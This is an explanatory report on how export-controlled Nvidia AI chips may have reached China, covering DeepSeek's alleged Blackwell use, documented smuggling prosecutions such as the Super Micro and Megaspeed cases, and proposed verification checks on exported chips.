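In July 2025 Bloomberg published an investigation based on documents rather than images. Its reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two regions west of the main inland hubs. They found 39 approved projects whose developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, including H100s and H200s. At the time, exporting either model to China required a licence that Washington was not expected to grant.

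Most of the planned chips were for a single compound in Yiwu, a desert county in eastern Xinjiang. Reporters who went there saw data centres under construction, but did not establish that the developers had the chips or had found anyone able to supply them.

Two former senior Biden administration officials told Bloomberg they believed China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total, less than a quarter of the 115,000 planned for these projects alone. People familiar with US investigations knew of no smuggling network large enough to deliver that many.

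Such a gap has an ordinary explanation. A Chinese developer applies for approval long before it buys servers, and it may name the best chip on the market to impress local officials or investors. The developers may also have hoped that Washington would relax its rules, as it later did for the H200. But open references to banned chips in official filings suggest that neither the developers nor the local governments expected trouble from Chinese authorities for wanting them.

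At 1.45 kilowatts each, 115,000 H100s need about 167 megawatts, three-quarters of the estimated capacity of the Bayin campus. Spread evenly over 39 projects, they would need little more than four megawatts per project, too little for the satellite method to work. But a compound with 80,000 of the chips would need about 116 megawatts, so images of Yiwu could show whether the developers had built enough cooling for that many. The images could not show whether they had filled the halls with Nvidia chips.

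Later estimates make the total look less far-fetched than it did in 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure means IT power, it equals about a million H100s or 740,000 B200s. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies. If the estimate is right, it weakens the argument that nobody could have supplied the desert projects, but it does not show that any of those chips went there.

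### What officials said about DeepSeek

The most prominent claim about restricted chips in Inner Mongolia came from a senior Trump administration official, who said on 23 February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and that these were probably at its data centre in the region. Reuters described this as a possible violation of US export controls. The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but said US policy was that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China".

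The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of its use of American chips. The official also said that DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips, according to a follow-up in The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*.

According to Arab News's version of the story, Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposed the "expansive use of export controls", a general objection that did not settle the question of the chips.

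The news site The Information had already reported a similar allegation, citing six unnamed sources who said DeepSeek had obtained several thousand Blackwells through a smuggling operation that used sham data centres as fronts. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The official's account agrees with The Information's, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two had separate sources.

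In June 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were concerned about a different possibility, that Chinese companies had acquired the chips through subsidiaries abroad. Their concern was about Chinese firms in general, but such purchases would explain how a company like DeepSeek could get Blackwells without bringing any to Inner Mongolia.

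### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek released its V4 models, presumably the ones the official meant, in April 2026. The company did not disclose which processors it had used for training, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here*. So at launch DeepSeek had not made the claim about Huawei that the official predicted. Huawei did announce that systems built on its Ascend 950 chips would run the finished model, but a developer can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

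DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method for overlapping calculation with communication between chips. The company tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware and published the code for the Nvidia version. Its engineers therefore had access to both makes, though such a test needs far fewer chips than a training run.

DeepSeek had been more open about earlier models. Its December 2024 paper on V3 reports 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, as Allen told Congress. DeepSeek used 2,048 of the chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days. In a January 2026 letter, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek use H800s efficiently for its R1 model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Neither the paper nor the letter is evidence that DeepSeek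 had Blackwells.

DeepSeek's silence about V4 is weak evidence that it used smuggled chips. A company with smuggled chips would have reason to keep quiet, but so would one that rented chips lawfully in Malaysia and wanted to protect its supplier, or one that did not want to advertise its dependence on Nvidia while Beijing was promoting Chinese chips.

### Traces in the published weights

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided a different kind of evidence. The analysis, by Will DePue, used DeepSeek's published model weights to identify the hardware.

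A developer starts training by setting a model's weights to random numbers. Software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and their pattern also depends on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes the weights but doesn't completely erase the pattern. DePue recovered traces of the starting numbers and searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for those that would reproduce them.

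DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800 and H100, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own account. The two V4 models matched Blackwell. The smaller, V4-Flash, matched a B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and the larger, V4-Pro, matched a GB200 or GB300, which have 152. If these matches are right, DeepSeek used at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

The statistical case is strong. Sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation, and with so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma. The main results for the Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue reproduced the V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell chip. The only alternative he identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which he ruled out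 for V4-Flash and considered very unlikely for V4-Pro. Exporting AMD's chips to China would also require a licence.

This makes the official's claim about the type of chip much more credible. It is also some evidence against the prediction that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators, since at least this one survived.

The evidence identifies only the chip that created the starting weights, and DeepSeek could in principle have moved those weights to other chips for training. The numbers in a file are also the same whether the chip was in Ulanqab, Shanghai or Malaysia. Unemployment Labs states that its findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

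Satellite images cannot fill the second gap because the training job is too small to show up in them. DePue estimates, from the size of V4-Pro and the amount of text it was trained on, that training took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two or three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. At 2.04 kilowatts each, 2,500 chips draw about five megawatts, or 2% of the estimated power of the Bayin campus. They would fit in 35 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A cluster of that size could occupy a corner of an ordinary data hall in Inner Mongolia without any visible change to the hall's cooling.

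### Other explanations and the evidence that would settle the matter

The claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia has three parts: that it used Blackwells, that it used them for the training itself, and that they were in Inner Mongolia. The weights strongly support the first part and make the second likely. The only public evidence for the third is the word of one unnamed official, who called the location probable. US officials had still released no technical evidence for their allegations when Unemployment Labs published its analysis.

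Several other accounts are compatible with the weights, and some of them involve no breach of the law.

| Explanation | Legal position | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek rented Blackwells abroad | Probably lawful before November 2026, under BIS's old opinions on remote use, though its May 2025 warning leaves some doubt | A rental contract, bills and usage logs covering about 2,500 chips for two or three months |
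| A subsidiary abroad bought the chips | Unlawful without a licence if its ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips never went there | Invoices, shipping papers and ownership records |
| DeepSeek created the starting weights on a few Blackwells and trained on other chips | Depends on where those few chips were and who owned them | Complete training logs that identify the hardware |
| DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia site holds older Nvidia chips, and the official's source mistook them for Blackwells | Lawful for H800s and H20s bought before their bans | Serial numbers and dated invoices |
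| DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | Unlawful without a licence, and nobody has reported one | Serial numbers from the site, together with logs that connect those chips to the training run |

The older-chip explanation is plausible because DeepSeek probably has a stock of A100s and Hopper chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. It would account for the official's remark about Inner Mongolia but not for the traces in the weights, so DeepSeek would also have to have used Blackwells elsewhere. Renting Blackwells abroad is consistent with those traces.

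Each party holds some of the missing evidence. DeepSeek could name its hardware, as it did for V3, and show where it ran the job. The US government could describe the basis of its claim, though that might expose its sources. If anyone obtained serial numbers from the site, Nvidia could compare them with its sales records. A photograph of a Blackwell rack in Ulanqab would be enough to show a probable export violation, but not that DeepSeek had trained V4 on that rack.

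## How restricted chips have reached China: the documented cases

Investigators who cannot enter a data hall in Ulanqab can instead trace chips forward from their sale. Any restricted accelerator in China has passed through several companies and crossed at least one border, and each step usually leaves a record. Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have charged at least twenty people over purchases or shipments of AI chips and servers. Most of these accusations are still unproven.

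### From Nvidia to the data hall

Some data-centre companies buy AI chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, or from resellers. The resellers are mostly small firms around the world that get their stock through a few large distributors (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). In the longest supply chain, a chip is sold four times before it is used, first to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally a data centre.

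Each company knows who its own customer is, but not necessarily who that customer sells to. Its legal responsibility for later sales is also limited. Nvidia and the builders are not liable for what a reseller does with a chip unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. A foreign reseller is liable under the Export Administration Regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine it without another government's help. However, the Justice Department has to get the reseller's managers arrested and extradited to put them in prison.

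Avellar and Grunewald conclude that auditors could not feasibly follow every chip through this network. They also expect document checks to work only against evaders of low or moderate skill, because companies can forge papers and hide their owners. In the largest American case, the documents listed the expected destination, a company in Southeast Asia that claimed to be the final user.

### The Super Micro case

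On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men connected with Super Micro, a server maker in California. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

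Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of the Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repackage and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The only diversion figure prosecutors gave in March was at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as diverted.

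Super Micro sent auditors to check on the servers in August 2025, and the Commerce Department sent inspectors in December, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working copies. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the copies for the government's visit.

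On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. They now allege that the group diverted servers partly for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly financed purchases, helped arrange shipments and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, which Washington introduced the controls to keep from getting such chips.

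Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026). Prosecutors allege that two months later Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Blackwell chips, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). The two accounts are consistent, since an order in Megaspeed's own name would presumably have failed.

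Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is awaiting trial. Sun signed a plea agreement in September and pleaded guilty in October. Chang and Shao are fugitives. The three conspiracy charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

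### Megaspeed and its imports

Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The company says its business is lawful. As of 8 December, prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang, its former head.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers US authorities had asked for records about the company late that year. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June; Super Micro says it had cut the company off four months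 earlier. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead, according to its *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026).

The New York Times gave a less flattering account, in which Commerce's investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not say which reports they meant. Both accounts could be true, since Commerce might have slowed down before Justice took over. Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). That was seventeen months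 after the inspection and about two weeks after press reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had made the case a public scandal. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after June 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found, in Malaysian trade records, that the company had imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. These would fill about 244 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and draw roughly 37 megawatts. Nvidia says its ban on sales and shipments to Megaspeed is still in place, though Commerce has since allowed it to send the company parts and replacement components. So many of Nvidia's newest chips are unlikely to be spare parts. Megaspeed might have bought them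 from a reseller, or a server builder might have filled an older order.

The imports may have been lawful. In November 2025 advanced chips could go to Malaysia without a licence, and Megaspeed was not yet on the blacklist. The sale would have broken US rules if Megaspeed failed the headquarters test, or if the seller knew that the chips would go on to China. Who controlled the company therefore matters, and accounts differ. US prosecutors allege that an executive they call "Owner-1", whom a Reuters source identified as Alice Huang, stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but kept a leadership role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

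Nvidia's records of what Megaspeed had are also in dispute. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 too low. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were there. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

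The discrepancies make Nvidia's checks weak evidence that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, but they don't show that 50,000 chips went to China. Poor record-keeping can produce a bad count, and a cloud company can legitimately store chips before installing them. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to take a full inventory. A count of working chips by serial number, compared with the sales records of every builder that supplied Megaspeed, could settle much of the argument.

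### Charges in Singapore and an inquiry in Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors rely on domestic laws against deceiving a supplier. In February 2025 police and customs officers began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, that may have made false declarations when buying servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that no foreign government had asked them to investigate. On 27 February prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and police were trying to find out whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere.

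By November 2026 Singapore had charged another executive, a Chinese national, over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes as charges brought*. If each server held eight accelerators, a common design, there would be about 7,300 accelerators in total. A fraud conviction in Singapore would establish that a buyer had lied to a seller, but not that the servers contained restricted chips or had reached China.

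Police ended their investigation of Alice Huang in February 2026 for lack of evidence, but Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation. Police concluded that Huang had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. They also complained of limited information. Singapore had asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and had received little by November 2026, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026).

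American prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment the month after Singapore's police reached their conclusion about Alice Huang. Nine months later, the prosecutors tied that case to Megaspeed. Their evidence might therefore have helped Singapore's police, although prosecutors often keep evidence secret while suspects are at large.

Malaysia is at an earlier stage. Its authorities have begun investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported AI hardware on to other countries.

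### The rack in Shanghai

The clearest case of a single restricted machine reaching China is the GB300 rack that Bloomberg reported in November 2026 at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, built the rack around 72 Blackwell chips, which Bloomberg identified from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). But AFP reported that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the Shanghai rack was the one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026).

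If the match is right, someone broke US law between the delivery in Malaysia and the installation in Shanghai, unless BIS had granted an undisclosed licence. Gigabyte says it does not know how the rack got to China. It requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and tells them not to rent the computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It has not named the customer, but believes it later made some smaller shipments to the same buyer. On 30 November it said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

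The same building may hold more such equipment. Reuters found in Chinese central bank records that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment as security for financing, and had registered much of it at the Shanghai site. One rack is worth $3.2 million, or little more than 1% of that total, at the price of about $45,000 a chip implied by Megaspeed's Malaysian imports. The rest could include more Blackwells, older chips that the companies bought lawfully, or Chinese accelerators.

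### How the cases came to light

Inspections have contributed less to uncovering cases than one might expect. The Commerce Department's December 2025 visit in the Super Micro case probably did not start the investigation, because Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the investigation had been running for more than a year. The authorities have not disclosed what first made them suspicious.

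| Case | What is known about how it came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | The first lead is not public. Security cameras later recorded the preparations for an inspection. | About ten months from the alleged shipments of spring 2025 to the first charges |
| Megaspeed | The Commerce Department's monitoring, then journalists' use of trade records | About two years from the start of the investigation to the blacklisting |
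| Servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia | An inquiry by Singapore's police and customs | First charges within the month, but a further charge 21 months later |
| Shanghai rack | Journalists' use of serial numbers in Chinese documents | About a year from sale to discovery |

These delays are long compared with the time it takes to train a model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated two or three months to train, so a company with diverted chips could complete several such runs before anyone exposed the purchase. Charges can deter other brokers, but by then the company would already have its trained models.

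Journalists have been able to find chips inside China because Chinese companies leave records there. Companies seeking financing must describe their collateral, and public buyers must describe what they want to buy. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro servers, which they bought from local resellers after the rules tightened in November 2023. But Reuters could not determine whether the resellers had acquired their stock before the change, so the purchases did not necessarily involve an unlawful export. Serial numbers can help here because a server's builder can use them to look up when it shipped the machine.

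### How many chips in total

Estimates of the total differ widely. SemiAnalysis estimates 1.5 gigawatts, or 740,000 to a million chips, which is roughly thirty to forty times the 25,000 that two former Biden administration officials suggested in 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated the same year that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000.

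The Super Micro case makes the lowest of these numbers, the officials' total of 25,000, hard to believe. At $45,000 a chip, the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025 would have contained about 11,000 chips, nearly half of that total. Company-1's total purchases would equal about 56,000 chips. The conversion is rough, because older chips cost less and the server around them adds to the price, but it would have to be badly wrong for 25,000 to be right. The case also weakens the objection that no known smuggling network could have supplied the 115,000 Nvidia chips planned for Xinjiang and Qinghai, because one network had handled about half that number if the allegations are true.

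The highest estimate, 740,000 chips, is harder to test. At the same price, those chips would have cost about $33 billion. The US government says its cases involve "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, so if the estimate is right, prosecutors have charged people over only a small part of the trade.

The estimates vary so much mainly because nobody knows what share of diversion is detected. Suppose the known cases add up to 50,000 chips. The true total would be 100,000 if investigators and journalists find half of all diverted chips, but 500,000 if they find a tenth. Subtracting the chips whose locations are known from total sales avoids this problem, but it makes every chip in an undisclosed lawful data centre look smuggled. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing, so subtracting the chips it lists would leave a large remainder.

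The estimates also measure different things, as the former officials gave a total for chips in China, while the think tank estimated the number smuggled in one year. The dollar figures for the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases can't simply be added together either. It has been clear since 8 December 2026 that the two cases overlap, so the $2.5 billion and the $4.8 billion may include some of the same servers.

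### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has maintained that it has seen no evidence of large-scale diversion. In early December 2026 Jensen Huang told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. SiliconANGLE reported on 2 December that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted.

One American case supports Nvidia's confidence in its checks. Soon after the first Super Micro charges, prosecutors accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring to send chips to China through Thailand. They allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth from a Californian hardware company, according to a Justice Department release reproduced in MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no chips from it, and that this proved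 its "due diligence process works well", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case Linked To*.

The Super Micro case is different because Nvidia's customer was a large, legitimate server builder, and the alleged diversion happened after the builder had sold the servers. Even a perfect check of that customer could have missed it. From its position in the chain, Nvidia would probably see no evidence of diversion even if diversion were common.

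The claim is now hard to defend as a description of what has happened to the chips. One participant in the Super Micro scheme has pleaded guilty, and a server builder has reportedly matched a rack in Shanghai to its own sales records. If prosecutors can prove that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks, they will have shown large-scale diversion. Nvidia itself now seems less certain. In the week of the hearings, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations.

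### Whether any of the chips went inland

Neither prosecutors nor journalists have publicly traced a chip in any of these cases to Inner Mongolia or another inland hub. The only documented address is in Shanghai. The evidence for Inner Mongolia is the unnamed official's claim about DeepSeek. Developers planned to install chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai, but nobody has shown that they obtained them.

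A large shipment could still have gone inland unnoticed. Megaspeed's November 2025 imports would need only about a sixth of the estimated power capacity of VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab.

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case probably know more than they have published about where in China the servers were to go. They say the defendants discussed the destinations in encrypted messages. Their March announcement does not name these places, but the messages could become evidence at Liaw's trial.

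## Checking records, premises and customers

Investigators usually learned of a diversion months after the chips had left for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could learn sooner by checking that exported chips are still where they should be, and that their buyers and users are who they claim to be. Avellar and Grunewald describe checks that they think BIS could introduce within about a year. Because BIS is small, they propose that exporters and independent auditors do much of the work. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting these auditors.

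| Check | Who could do it | Main cost | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Staff time, though software could read most of the papers | Low |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | Travel and a lot of staff time | High |
| Fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Secure cameras at every site | Medium |
| Live video tour | Auditor or BIS, with the site's staff | Staff time on both sides | Medium |
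| Short-notice return | Auditor or BIS picks the chips, owner sends them | Secure storage and trained staff at US diplomatic posts | High |
| Ownership check | Exporter, auditor or screening company | Research on each high-risk customer | Medium |
| Audit of ownership checks | Auditor, then BIS | Reports on each large customer, and BIS staff to review them | Medium |
| Declared use against line of business | Auditor | Local expertise | Low |
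| Audit of rented capacity | Cloud provider, then auditor or BIS | Compiling logs and bills twice a year | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement and do not come from tests. A "high" rating means that state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shells, and brokers who specialise in supplying banned users would all find the check hard to evade.

### Shipping records

Checking paperwork comes first because it is cheap and gives inspectors a list of chips to look for. The checker picks a random sample of exported chips and compares the licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of use to see whether the parties, quantities and destination match. The checker then follows the goods through the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the carrier's record of what it took and for whom) and the warehouse's receipts. If an invoice lists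 100 servers and the warehouse in Malaysia logged 60, the checker needs an explanation for the other 40.

BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it uses it. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves the United States. These filings are confidential, so BIS would have to give outside auditors access to them.

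Smugglers can forge papers, and records become harder to get once a foreign reseller owns the chips. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use record checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers.

### Visiting the site

Before an inspection, the company sends its licence, a plan of its racks, its delivery logs, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will guide the visitors. The inspectors choose a random sample of chips, read the serial numbers and compare them with the numbers reported to BIS. They take photographs that record the time and place, and write a report on anything that doesn't match.

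BIS often lacks a good inventory to check a company's chips against. Its licence and shipping records show how many chips the company has received over the years, but not how many it still has, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. Data centres in the validated end-user scheme must keep one and report to BIS every six months, and BIS could extend that duty to others. Even without an inventory, an inspector can notice that a building is too small for the number of chips its owner has bought.

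Inspectors can also be shown fakes. Prosecutors say that the dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried serial-number stickers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check everyone's credentials, examine the labels for tampering and make sure the equipment works. The best test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the cryptographic key inside it. This takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors would use it on fewer chips.

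Because visits are expensive, the two researchers would keep them for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found something odd.

### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to look at every chip. If a fraction *p* of a shipment is missing, each random check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a chip that is present. For *n* checks:

Probability of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

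If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 random checks give a just over 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the same chance takes 299 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing fraction, which gives 60 and 300 in these cases.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the shipment, unless the shipment is small. If 5% of the 17,544 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 had gone missing (877 chips, worth about $39 million), 59 random checks would very probably have found at least one missing. If ten chips are missing from a shipment of 1,000, 258 checks are enough, compared with 299 for a large shipment with the same 1% missing.

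This works only if the sample is drawn at random from the seller's list of shipped chips. If the operator chooses which chips to show, 59 successful checks prove only that it has at least 59 chips. An operator that learns early enough which chips were selected could also bring them back for the visit.

Chips also tend to disappear by the server or the rack, which makes checks within one rack much less informative. Suppose Megaspeed's chips were in 244 racks of 72 chips each, and 12 whole racks were missing. An inspector who examined all 72 chips in one randomly chosen rack would have only a 5% chance of discovering the loss. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would need to visit 53 racks.

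The formula also assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake. If they miss fakes half the time, they need 119 checks instead of 59 to detect a 5% loss, and if they always miss them, no number of checks is enough.

BIS picks suspicious shipments to check, which is a sensible way to catch violators but cannot show how common violations are. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) reports that officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 38 "unfavorable", meaning they found signs of a violation, and could not complete another 94. Together these make up about a fifth of the checks, but that share cannot be applied to all such exports.

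### Video and short-notice returns

Video lets an auditor inspect a site without travelling there. In one version, fixed cameras film the racks continuously. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate, so the auditor knows which device the footage comes from. Each is also in view of another camera, which would record any tampering. In the other version, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions to open a certain rack, show a serial number or hold up a code the auditor has just made up.

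The main danger is a convincing AI-generated video of a compliant data centre. Such a video is harder to produce in real time if the inspector gives unpredictable instructions. Laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items, would give a forger a second system to deceive. Neither measure shows whether a server with the right sticker is a dummy, and this is presumably even harder to judge on a screen than in person.

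In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting known nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. A camera in a declared data centre in Malaysia likewise cannot show an undeclared one in Shanghai. The agency later began to assess all the information about a country's nuclear capabilities together.

Under a short-notice return scheme, BIS would keep a register of chip serial numbers and owners, pick some chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

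A flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours, so the deadline alone would not prove that a chip had been in the right country. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send a chip secretly from somewhere else. An owner might also transfer a serial number from a missing chip to another one, so the embassy staff would need training to spot this. Above all, the register does not exist yet, and covering resold chips would require help from foreign companies and governments. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

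They expect the burden on owners to be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. How much returns would add to that depends on how many chips the owner has. An owner of 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year, so returning 59 more would add 13%. An owner of 1,000 replaces four or five, so 59 returns would be more than ten times as many. For small owners, BIS could draw the sample from all the chips in a country, but it would then learn very little about any one company.

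For chips that are already running, measuring the delay of their replies could help BIS decide which sites to visit.

### Who the customer is

A chip may be in the right building but belong to the wrong company. Exporters already collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts. For high-risk customers, Avellar and Grunewald propose also collecting the owners' names and stakes, the directors' names, the data centre's address and the purpose of the purchase. The exporter would check all the names against the US government's restricted-party lists, often through a commercial screening service, and sign a form confirming that it had resolved any red flags.

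This check can miss a buyer hidden behind several companies if the screening service's records are old or incomplete. It also happens before the sale, so it cannot detect a later change in the customer's ownership.

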